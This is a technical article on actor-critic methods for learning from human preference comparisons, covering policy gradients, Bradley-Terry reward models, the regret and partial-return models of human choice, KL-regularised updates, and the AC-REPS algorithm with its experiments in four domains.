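# Actor-critic methods for preference-based reinforcement learning objectives

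## Policies, critics and comparisons between trajectories

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that controls a robot arm, improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent usually receives a number called the reward after each action, and its task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns from comparisons instead of a reward. An evaluator, usually a person, watches two examples of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and the agent learns what to do from a collection of these judgements.

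Actor-critic methods train an agent using two learned functions, an actor and a critic. The actor is a parameterised policy, usually a neural network that maps a state to a distribution over actions. The critic estimates the future return from a state or a state-action pair, and the training procedure uses this estimate to adjust the actor. Because the critic's output is a number and preference data consists of comparisons between trajectories, an actor-critic method for preferences must either turn the comparisons into something a critic can estimate or train the actor without that estimate.

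Learning from comparisons is worth the trouble because reward functions are hard to write. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera sees no dirt, and which may cover the dirt up instead of removing it. In cancer treatment, the designer wants above all to avoid the patient's death, but an infinitely negative reward breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite value. Comparisons spare the designer these choices, but each one carries very little information.

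### The decision process and the policy

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. At time $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives the reward $r_t$ and moves to $s_{t+1}$. The next state depends only on the current state and action. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent therefore gains nothing from remembering its history, because there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

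Write the policy as $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network. If the actions are discrete, such as the moves in a board game, the network outputs one number $z_a$ per action and a softmax function turns these into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(z_a)}{\sum_b \exp(z_b)}.$$

For continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the network typically outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution, from which the agent draws its action. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also lists diffusion models as a more expressive choice, useful when several quite different actions are good in the same state.

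A trajectory $\tau$ is a sequence of states and actions produced by acting in the environment. Its probability is the product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

$$p_\theta(\tau)=P(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The return of a trajectory is its discounted total reward, $R(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t r_t$. Three averages of the return matter for everything that follows. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return when the agent starts in $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent starts in $s$, takes action $a$, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them,

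$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s),$$

and measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. If the policy earns 10 on average from some state and turning left earns 12, the advantage of turning left there is 2. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the advantage in any state is zero.

In the preference-based version of the problem, Wirth and colleagues replace $r$ in the MDP with an unknown probability that an evaluator will prefer one trajectory to another. The agent observes only a finite set of judgements drawn from this probability, some of which may contradict each other.

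### The policy gradient and what a critic adds

Suppose for now that rewards are available. Training the actor means changing $\theta$ so that the expected return $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$ goes up, and for that one needs the gradient of $J$. The useful trick is the identity $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, which turns the gradient of an average into an average that the agent can estimate by acting:

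$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

The transition probabilities vanish in the second step because they do not depend on $\theta$, so the agent need not know how the environment works. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, which means that one can replace $R(\tau)$ at step $t$ by the reward still to come. The average of that quantity is $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$. The result is the policy-gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved in 1999:

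$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$, discounted by time. Changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits, but the formula is practical because it needs no term for this effect.

The simplest algorithm built on it is REINFORCE, from Ronald Williams. It runs the policy, records the reward that followed each action, and uses that single number in place of $Q^\pi$. This gives the right gradient on average, but individual estimates can be far off. Suppose there is one state and two actions, with rewards 101 and 99. A single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of the first action to $\sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, and that probability is currently one half. The derivative of the log-probability is then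 $+\tfrac12$ for the first action and $-\tfrac12$ for the second, so a single sample gives a gradient estimate of either 50.5 or −49.5. The true gradient is their average, 0.5, so each estimate is off by 50, a hundred times the size of the gradient.

Subtracting 100 from both rewards fixes this. The two possible estimates become $\tfrac12\times 1$ and $-\tfrac12\times(-1)$, both exactly 0.5. In general, subtracting a baseline $b(s)$ that depends only on the state leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the action probabilities in each state sum to one and so $\sum_a b(s)\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla 1=0$. It can also reduce the variance a great deal. The natural baseline is the state value $V^\pi(s)$, which makes the weight on each action its advantage. Since $V^\pi$ isn't known in advance, a second network, the critic, is trained to predict the return from each state. Sutton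 and colleagues thought that learning a value function to reduce the variance was essential for fast learning.

A critic that serves only as a baseline cannot bias the gradient, however bad its predictions. Most actor-critic methods ask more of it. Instead of waiting for the whole return, they take one real reward and let the critic fill in the rest, a practice known as bootstrapping. The estimate of the advantage is then

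$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1})-V_\phi(s_t),$$

where $V_\phi$ is the critic with weights $\phi$. This temporal-difference (TD) error contains the randomness of a single step, so it is far less noisy than a full return. But it inherits the critic's mistakes. If the critic overrates by 5 the state to which one action leads, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the estimate for that action is too high by 4.5 no matter how many samples the agent collects. Using ten real rewards before handing over to the critic shrinks the effect of an error of the same size to about 1.7, and brings back the noise of ten steps. Generalised advantage estimation, which many later methods use, blends estimates of different lengths.

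Konda and Tsitsiklis, working independently of Sutton's group and at the same time, examined the effect of the bias in *Actor-Critic Algorithms* by comparing two critics. With a critic whose TD updates amount to using full returns, they could show that the gradient of the actor's objective gets arbitrarily close to zero, as it should at a local optimum. For a critic that bootstraps, they could show only that the gradient repeatedly becomes small, with a guarantee that improves as the amount of bootstrapping falls. They still expected the bootstrapping critic to do better in practice because its variance is much smaller. Both groups also found that a critic has to be right only in the directions in which the actor's parameters can move the policy. If the critic's features match the actor's in the prescribed way, the learned critic gives the exact gradient. Tsitsiklis remarked to Sutton's group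 that a critic linear in those features may be the only kind to satisfy this condition, so a deep network used as a critic has no such guarantee.

The critic estimates the value of the current policy, so each actor update makes its estimates slightly out of date. Konda and Tsitsiklis therefore let the actor take much smaller steps than the critic. The proofs of stability and convergence by Zorba, Šiška and Szpruch (2025), in *Convergence of an Actor-Critic Gradient Flow for Entropy Regularised MDPs*, also depend on the actor learning more slowly than the critic.

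The policy gradient theorem averages over states and actions that the current policy produces, so on-policy methods collect fresh data after each change to the actor. Off-policy methods also learn from data from other or earlier policies. Some correct the average with an importance weight, such as the ratio of an action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that took it.

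### From comparisons to a loss function

Evaluators can compare single actions, whole trajectories or parts of trajectories. If they compare two actions in the same state, the algorithm only has to learn to pick the winner, but the evaluator has to foresee the long-run consequences of each action. If they compare whole trajectories, the evaluator only has to look at outcomes, but the algorithm has to work out what produced them. Wirth and colleagues describe trajectory preferences as the most general and most widely used form. Long trajectories are tedious to watch, so evaluators often see segments, which are short pieces of a trajectory, usually of fixed length. Here $\tau^+$ denotes the segment that won a comparison and $\tau^-$ the one that lost. Preferred and non-preferred data are collections of winners and losers respectively, which may be trajectories, segments or single actions.

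To learn from comparisons by maximum likelihood one needs a model of how evaluators choose. Nearly all the work uses the Bradley-Terry model. Give each option a positive strength $w$ and let the chance of winning be the option's share of the total, $w_1/(w_1+w_2)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, $w=\exp(u)$, and dividing top and bottom by $\exp(u_1)$ gives

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{u_1}}{e^{u_1}+e^{u_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_1-u_2)}}=\sigma(u_1-u_2).$$

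The probability of preferring one option over another is the logistic function of the difference in their scores. The score of a segment is usually the sum of the rewards along it, $\hat R(\tau)=\sum_t\hat r(s_t,a_t)$, where $\hat r$ is a reward model, a network fitted to comparisons that gives a numeric reward to states, actions or whole responses.

If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product of such terms. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and yields the loss that the reward model has to minimise:

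$$L(\hat r)=-\sum_{(\tau^+,\tau^-)}\log\sigma\big(\hat R(\tau^+)-\hat R(\tau^-)\big).$$

When an evaluator declares a tie, the usual treatment is to count half a win for each side.

Suppose the reward model gives one segment a return of 3 and another a return of 2. The predicted probability that an evaluator prefers the first is $\sigma(1)=1/(1+e^{-1})\approx 0.73$. If the evaluator does prefer it, the loss is $-\log 0.73\approx 0.31$. If the evaluator prefers the other segment, the loss is $-\log 0.27\approx 1.31$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the difference in returns has a magnitude equal to the probability the model gave to the segment the evaluator rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so comparisons that the model already predicts correctly and with confidence hardly change it.

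Returns of 103 and 102 would also give a probability of 0.73, because only the difference between the returns matters. Returns of 30 and 20 would give a probability above 0.9999. The scale of the fitted reward therefore reflects both how consistently people choose and how much better one segment is than the other.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length, but it can change the best policy, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) explains. Suppose an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the exit. Adding 2 to each reward makes every step worth +1, so the best policy is to stay in the maze for ever. The problem disappears if every episode has the same length, and Knox and colleagues suspect this is partly why so many experiments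 fix episode length.

### Partial return or regret

A segment's partial return is the sum of the rewards inside it, and the model above assumes that people judge segments by this sum. Knox and colleagues doubt that they do. In one segment, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In another, a car swerves away from the wall and scrapes its side. The first segment has the higher partial return because only the scrape has lost any reward so far, but most people would surely pick the second.

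Their alternative is regret, which measures how far a segment departs from optimal decisions. Let $V^*$, $Q^*$ and $A^*=Q^*-V^*$ be the values and the advantage under an optimal policy. The optimal advantage of an action is zero if the action is optimal and negative otherwise, and regret is the sum of these shortfalls with the sign reversed. The two preference models then differ in a single function $g$:

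$$P(\tau^1\succ\tau^2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t g(s^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t g(s^2_t,a^2_t)\Big),$$

with $g=r$ for partial return and $g=A^*$ for regret. When transitions are deterministic, the sum of advantages telescopes and regret becomes

$$\text{regret}(\tau)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big).$$

Unlike partial return, regret depends on the values of a segment's start and end states. In a grid where each step gives a reward of −1, any two segments of two steps have the same partial return, −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each with probability 0.5. If the agent walks two steps towards the goal in the first segment, the state value rises by 2 and the regret is 0. If it walks two steps away in the second, the value falls by 2 and the regret is 4. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first segment with probability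 $\sigma(4)\approx 0.98$.

Knox and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons, preferences based on regret always contain enough information to recover the set of optimal policies. Preferences based on partial return do not in several settings, including when the evaluator never errs. For example, suppose a gamble wins some amount or loses 10, each with probability one half, and a safe option is worth 0. An evaluator who judges by outcomes without error ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. These rankings can't show whether the gamble is worth taking, though it is a bad choice when the prize is 9 and a good one when it is 11. Noise helps the partial-return model here, because the frequency of errors carries information about the size of the differences.

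The team recruited subjects on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test which model better fits human preferences. Subjects played a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with the rewards explained as gains and losses in dollars. After the team filtered out subjects who had not understood the task, 50 subjects and 1,812 preferences remained. The average log-loss on held-out comparisons was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial-return model, where guessing gives 0.69. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.57 and 0.54 for the answer the subject gave, so the regret model fit better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. The regret model also led to better policies, mostly when data were scarce. With large shares of the dataset, both models led to near-optimal behaviour, though part of the data came from a second round of collection whose only purpose was to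 help the partial-return model.

The evidence comes from one small game in which the researchers could compute $V^*$. Obtaining $V^*$ is the obstacle in a realistic task, because the optimal values change whenever the reward model does, and the algorithm has to estimate them again before it can evaluate the loss. The regret model also assumes that evaluators can recognise good decisions, which will be less true where they have little expertise. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) still describes partial return as the most common model, citing its simplicity and the amount of research that uses it.

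*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. The fitting procedure is identical in both cases, so the network called a reward model would actually approximate $A^*$. This mistake is fairly benign. Under an exact $A^*$, the best action in every state earns 0 and all others earn less, so the optimal policies stay the same and the optimal value of every state is 0. An agent could then act well by taking the highest-scoring action in each state, with no critic and no planning. However, if approximation errors lift the best score above zero at several points on a loop, an agent that treats the scores as reward can accumulate reward by going round it repeatedly. The paper concludes that using the learned advantage greedily is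 simpler and better than running reinforcement learning on it. If people do judge by regret, some of the work that critics do in preference-based methods is unnecessary.

### Entropy, KL divergence and the shape of the optimal policy

Whatever scores the actor trains on, they are estimates, and a policy that puts all its weight on the action with the highest estimate will exploit the errors too. It also stops trying anything else. Entropy regularisation counters this with a term in the objective that rewards the policy for keeping its action distribution spread out. For a single state with a finite number of actions and fixed values $Q(a)$, the problem is to maximise

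$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,Q(a)-\lambda\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

over all probability distributions $\pi$. The second term is $\lambda$ times the entropy, and $\lambda>0$ sets its weight. Add a multiplier $\nu$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to $\pi(a)$ to zero:

$$Q(a)-\lambda\big(\log\pi(a)+1\big)-\nu=0.$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$, and letting the constraint fix the constant, gives

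$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\exp(Q(a)/\lambda)}{\sum_b\exp(Q(b)/\lambda)}.$$

The objective is strictly concave, so this softmax over the action values is the only optimum. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the policy becomes greedy, and as $\lambda$ grows, it approaches the uniform distribution. Subtracting the same amount from every $Q(a)$ does not change the policy, so advantages can be used in place of action values.

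KL regularisation holds the policy close to some other policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$ is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. To maximise $\sum_a\pi(a)Q(a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, define

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\exp\!\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big),\qquad Z=\sum_b\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\exp\!\big(Q(b)/\lambda\big).$$

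Then $Q(a)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}+\lambda\log Z$, and substituting this into the objective gives $\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy reweighted in favour of high-value actions. With a uniform reference, the formula reduces to the entropy case.

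In a task with many steps, $Q$ includes the future regularisation terms and depends on the policy itself, so applying the formula once is not enough to find the optimal policy. An algorithm can apply it repeatedly, each time reweighting the current policy by the exponential of its advantages and then estimating new ones. Zorba and colleagues study this scheme, called policy mirror descent. Their set-up has two KL terms. One compares the policy with a fixed reference and is part of the objective, so it changes which policy is optimal. The other compares the new policy with the previous one and only limits the size of each step. With continuous actions, the KL divergence can be infinite, for instance between a deterministic policy and a Gaussian.

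With two actions, dividing through by the numerator turns the entropy-regularised optimum into

$$\pi^*(a_1)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(Q(a_1)-Q(a_2))/\lambda\big)}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{Q(a_1)-Q(a_2)}{\lambda}\right).$$

This is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Action values of 3 and 2 with $\lambda=1$ again give a probability of 0.73, but this is now how often the agent takes the better action, and no evaluator is involved. If the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ takes the better action only 20% of the time, the regularised optimum takes it about 40% of the time rather than 73%.

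The coincidence is useful because one can run the formula backwards. Solving the KL-regularised optimum for the difference in values gives

$$Q(a_1)-Q(a_2)=\lambda\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(a_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_1)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(a_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_2)}\right],$$

and the right-hand side contains only probabilities that the actor can compute. Put it into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the score difference, and comparisons train the policy with no separate reward model. The step is valid if evaluators really do compare the quantity called $Q$ here, and if the policy is the optimum for that $Q$. For two actions from the same state this may be reasonable. For two segments with different states along the way it takes further assumptions.

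### One judgement for many steps

A comparison applies to a segment as a whole, but the policy gradient requires a weight for every action in it. The Bradley-Terry loss does little to help assign these weights. Under the partial-return model, its derivative with respect to the predicted reward is the same for every step of the winning segment, and equal and opposite for every step of the losing one. If a segment wins, the loss pushes up the predicted rewards of a good move and the blunder next to it equally. Only other comparisons, in which the two moves do not appear in the same segment, can separate them, and many different assignments of reward to steps may fit the data equally well.

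Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps caused the overall result. It also arises in ordinary reinforcement learning, but there the agent sees when each reward arrives. Wirth and colleagues add that the problem is particularly hard when the two trajectories start in different states, since one may be preferred because of an easier start rather than better actions. In 2017 they knew of no algorithm that could handle such pairs. The regret model can in principle correct for the difference because it subtracts the value of the starting state, but that value is unknown and a critic has to estimate it.

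## AC-REPS: an early critic-based method with bounded policy updates

If each state has a numeric score, a critic can add up these scores and help spread a judgement about a whole trajectory over its steps. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) built an actor-critic method on this idea in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* and called it actor critic relative entropy policy search (AC-REPS). The method limits how far each update may move the policy, as measured by relative entropy, also called the KL divergence.

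### The objective and its replacement

Given a list of comparisons, the policy that Wirth and colleagues would ideally like to find is

$$\arg\max_\pi\sum_k\big[p_\pi(\tau_k^+)-p_\pi(\tau_k^-)\big],$$

where $p_\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy $\pi$ produces the trajectory $\tau$. The policy should make the winners likely and the losers unlikely. This formula contains no reward and no critic, but it is hard to optimise directly. Unlike the ordinary policy gradient, which averages over trajectories the agent has just sampled, this sum runs over a fixed list. The gradient of each term is $p_\pi(\tau)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, and computing the factor in front requires a model of the environment. The sum also covers only trajectories that someone has already compared, whereas the policy has to discover better ones.

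Wirth and colleagues' survey describes two earlier attempts to learn policies directly from comparisons. Wilson and colleagues judged a policy by how close its trajectories came to the preferred and rejected ones, which requires a meaningful measure of distance between trajectories. Busa-Fekete and colleagues ranked policies by comparing the trajectories they produced, and needed new comparisons for every pair of policies. AC-REPS instead fits a utility function to the comparisons, which can also score trajectories that nobody has judged, and trains the policy to maximise it. However, the fit ignores what the environment allows the agent to do, and Wirth and colleagues concede that it is unclear how errors in the utility translate into losses for the policy.

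The term "utility" distinguishes this estimate, which changes as comparisons accumulate, from a fixed reward. In each iteration, AC-REPS refits the utility to all comparisons so far, uses it to improve the policy, runs the new policy to collect trajectories, and asks the evaluator for a new comparison.

### Fitting a utility to comparisons

The utility of a state is a weighted sum of features, $u(s)=w^\top f(s)$. In a small grid world there is one feature per field, so any utility is possible. In continuous domains the features are radial basis functions, smooth bumps centred on states that the agent has visited. The utility of a trajectory is then $w^\top F(\tau)$, where $F(\tau)=\sum_t\gamma^t f(s_t)$, and each comparison has a margin

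$$d_k=w^\top\big(F(\tau_k^+)-F(\tau_k^-)\big),$$

which should be positive. The survey notes that methods of this kind set $\gamma=1$ in this sum, since evaluators should not have to think about discounting. Suppose the winner spent 40 steps in field A and 10 in field B, the loser did the reverse, and they otherwise visited the same fields equally often. The margin is $30(w_A-w_B)$, so the comparison shows that A is better than B and says nothing about the fields whose visits cancel.

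Many weight vectors can satisfy the same comparisons, some of them with tiny margins. Wirth and colleagues tried two ways of choosing among them, both adapted from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert demonstrations. The first is a linear program that maximises the total margin but counts negative margins double:

$$\max_w\sum_k c(d_k)\quad\text{with } |w_j|\le 1,\qquad c(x)=\begin{cases}x & x>0\\ 2x & x\le 0.\end{cases}$$

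The limits on the weights keep the margins bounded. A solver needs less than a tenth of a second. However, a large margin on one comparison can outweigh a mistake on another. For example, margins of 5 and −1 score 3, while margins of 1 and 1 score 2, so the program would select the first utility even though it gets a comparison wrong.

The second version is Bayesian. It places a Gaussian prior on $w$ and uses the likelihood

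$$\prod_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbf 1(d_k>0)+\frac1n\,\sigma(m\,d_k)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf 1(d_k>0)$ is 1 if the margin is positive and 0 otherwise, and $m$ sets the steepness. The $\sigma$ term is the Bradley-Terry probability. With ten comparisons, each satisfied one contributes a factor of at least 0.95 and each violated one at most 0.05. Correcting one mistake therefore raises the likelihood at least 19-fold, while larger margins on the other nine can raise it by a factor of 1.6 at most. This posterior has no closed form, so the team drew 100,000 samples from it, after discarding as many again, and used either the most likely sample or the mean. Sampling took between 80 and 150 seconds per fit.

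Such a strict priority makes sense if the evaluator never makes mistakes. Wirth (2017), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation that extends AC-REPS, dropped the indicator and kept only the Bradley-Terry term because of evidence from chess. Wirth compared preferences derived from human annotations of games with a chess engine's hand-crafted evaluation function. The two agreed on 61% to 69% of pairs from neighbouring grades, such as a slight and a moderate advantage, and on 83% of pairs from opposite extremes. Errors in the engine's evaluations may explain some of the disagreement, but agreement rose with the difference in quality, as a logistic model predicts.

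### A critic that reuses old transitions

The critic must estimate $Q$ for the current policy and utility, which have both changed since the last iteration. AC-REPS therefore keeps every transition $(s_i,a_i,s_i')$ the agent has made and relabels it with a new utility $u_i=w^\top f(s_i)$ and a new next action $a_i'$, drawn from the current policy in $s_i'$. The old transitions remain valid because $Q^\pi(s,a)$ takes the first action as given and the environment alone determines the next state, so the policy matters only from the next action onwards.

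The critic is linear, $Q(s,a)=\beta^\top h(s,a)$, with features $h$ of the state and action. Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) chooses the weights $\beta$ so that the TD errors cancel when one weights them by each feature and adds them up:

$$\sum_i h_i\big(u_i+\gamma\beta^\top h_i'-\beta^\top h_i\big)=0,$$

where $h_i=h(s_i,a_i)$ and $h_i'=h(s_i',a_i')$. This is a system of linear equations, so the algorithm can solve it at once without choosing a step size. Wirth and colleagues added regularisation to make the solution more robust, and Wirth later drew four next actions per transition because a single draw gave poor estimates. When the features cannot represent $Q$ exactly, the fit still favours states and actions that are common in the stored data, which may be ones that the current policy rarely visits.

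### Deriving the bounded update

The update comes from Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*. Let $q(s,a)$ be the joint distribution of states and actions under the old policy and $p(s,a)$ the new one. AC-REPS solves

$$\max_p\sum_{s,a}p(s,a)\,Q(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\le\varepsilon,\quad \sum_{s,a}p(s,a)f(s)=\hat f,\quad \sum_{s,a}p(s,a)=1,$$

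where $\hat f$ is the average feature vector of the observed states. The constraint on the features is there because $p$ covers states as well as actions. Without it, the solution could score well by putting more probability on good states, but a policy chooses only actions.

Introduce a multiplier $\eta$ for the KL bound, a vector $v$ for the features and $\lambda$ for the total probability, and write $V(s)=v^\top f(s)$. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to $p(s,a)$ to zero gives

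$$Q(s,a)-\eta\Big(\log\frac{p(s,a)}{q(s,a)}+1\Big)-V(s)-\lambda=0.$$

Solving for $p$, and letting the last constraint fix $\lambda$, yields

$$p(s,a)=\frac1Z\,q(s,a)\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\eta}\Big),\qquad Z=\sum_{s,a}q(s,a)\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\eta}\Big).$$

This is the KL-regularised optimum from the previous section with the old policy as the reference. There, the designer picked the strength of the penalty. Here the designer picks the bound $\varepsilon$, and the algorithm works out $\eta$ by substituting the solution back into the Lagrangian, which leaves the dual function

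$$D(\eta,v)=\eta\varepsilon+v^\top\hat f+\eta\log Z.$$

For any positive $\eta$ and any $v$, $D$ is an upper bound on what the constrained problem can achieve, and minimising it gives the best value. Its derivative with respect to $\eta$ is

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial\eta}=\varepsilon-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

If the new distribution is closer to the old one than the bound allows, the derivative with respect to $\eta$ is positive, so the minimisation lowers $\eta$ and the update becomes greedier. If the new distribution is too far from the old one, the minimisation raises $\eta$. It normally stops where the divergence equals $\varepsilon$. The derivative with respect to $v$ is the difference between $\hat f$ and the average features under $p$, so the same minimisation enforces the constraint on the states. The function is convex. In practice, an average over samples replaces the sum in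 $Z$.

Setting $\eta$ this way suits preference-based learning particularly well because comparisons only loosely determine the scale of a utility. In the linear program, that scale depends on the arbitrary limits on the weights. If every $Q$ value doubles, the best $\eta$ and $V$ also double, so the policy update stays the same. With a fixed $\eta$, scaling up the utility would make the policy greedier.

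The $V$ in the exponent is a multiplier, not the state value that a critic would learn. If the features distinguish all states, $V(s)$ equals $\eta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\eta)$ up to a constant. Ignoring the constant, it lies between the average and the maximum of the action values. Within a single state, the difference between $V$ and the state value cancels, so one can read the weights there as exponentiated advantages. The table shows these weights for three actions that were equally likely under the old policy.

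| Advantage | Weight, $\eta=1$ | New probability | Weight, $\eta=0.5$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.67 | 7.39 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Halving $\eta$ squares each weight, which raises the ratio between the best and worst action from about 7 to about 55. The KL divergence from the old policy is 0.27 at $\eta=1$ and 0.66 at $\eta=0.5$, so setting $\varepsilon=0.27$ would give $\eta=1$ here. Even the worst action has a positive weight, and it loses probability only because better actions gain it.

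### Fitting the actor by weighted maximum likelihood

The solution gives new probabilities only for the states and actions in the sample. To extend them to the whole space, AC-REPS looks for the policy $\tilde\pi$ with the smallest expected KL divergence from the solution. The part of this divergence that depends on $\tilde\pi$ is $-\sum p\log\tilde\pi$. Since the samples come from $q$, an average over them needs the importance weight $p/q$, which is the exponential weight up to the constant $Z$. The actor's objective is therefore

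$$\max_{\tilde\pi}\ \frac1N\sum_i\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s_i,a_i)-V(s_i)}{\eta}\Big)\log\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i).$$

This is maximum likelihood estimation that gives better actions more weight, so it works with any model that accepts weighted data. Wirth and colleagues used a Gaussian process, which predicts a mean and a variance for the action in each state from the sampled actions in similar states.

The comparisons affect the actor only through the utility. The sum above includes actions from all sampled trajectories, whether or not an evaluator saw them, and doesn't separate preferred from non-preferred data. Two later methods, PAWS and OPAC, apply the same weighting to segments when learning from a fixed set of comparisons.

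### Why the bound matters for comparisons

If the three actions in the table are torques of 1, 0 and −1, the old policy has a mean torque of 0 and a variance of 0.67. After the weighted fit with $\eta=1$, the mean is 0.58 and the variance is 0.42. With $\eta=0.5$, the mean is 0.85 and the variance is 0.16. The smaller $\eta$ gives a greedier update, which gains more immediately but leaves much less variation for the next round.

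Peters and colleagues introduced the bound to slow this loss, because a policy that turns greedy too early often settles on a poor solution. Even with the bound, in a simulated table-tennis task where the policy had to choose among stored strokes, a policy that started with a success rate of about 24% could get stuck at about 39%. Better starting policies reached up to 59%.

Learning from preferences gives a second reason to keep some variation, because the agent generates the trajectories that the evaluator compares. If they are all alike, the difference $F(\tau^+)-F(\tau^-)$ is close to zero and the comparison provides little information about the utility. AC-REPS explores only through the randomness of the policy. From each batch of new trajectories, it selects the one with the highest estimated utility for the evaluator to compare with the best trajectory so far.

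Wirth varied the bound $\varepsilon$ and found that a high value makes new trajectories differ from old ones, while a low value keeps enough variety within a batch to offer a good choice of comparisons. In a grid world, the best compromise was near 0.3. On a pendulum task, results improved as $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.1 to 0.2 and got worse towards 0.4. The setting made little difference in two other domains.

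When the utility changes, the latest policy may no longer be the best one found so far. Wirth therefore began each update from the past policy with the highest estimated value under the new utility. In the grid world, this meant going back 2.6 policies on average at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 4.4 at $\varepsilon=0.5$.

### Experiments in four domains

Wirth and colleagues tested AC-REPS with a simulated evaluator that always preferred the trajectory with the higher total reward. Each iteration collected ten trajectories and used one comparison, except the first, which used two. They ran 20 trials in each domain except the last, where they ran ten.

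The grid world has 25 fields, whose rewards fall from 1 in one corner to 1/256 in the opposite corner, and the agent's chosen move succeeds half the time. The baseline was the method from *Programming by Feedback* (Schoenauer, Akrour and colleagues, 2014). It also maintains a distribution over utilities, but before each query it fully optimises the policy against a criterion for choosing useful queries. This requires either a simulator and a policy with few parameters, or many transitions collected in advance. AC-REPS did better than this baseline over about 25 comparisons, and the linear program did better than both Bayesian variants.

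The second task, again with about 25 comparisons, was to balance a bicycle for 50 time steps. The linear program and the posterior mean performed almost equally well. There was no fair baseline, because the earlier method used a simulator and a neural-network policy.

In the third task, the agent must swing up a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The linear program was the fastest to reach a return of about −1,900, where progress slowed for all variants for a while. The most likely Bayesian sample then improved fastest over 40 comparisons. The posterior mean did worst, so extra computation did not reliably produce a better utility.

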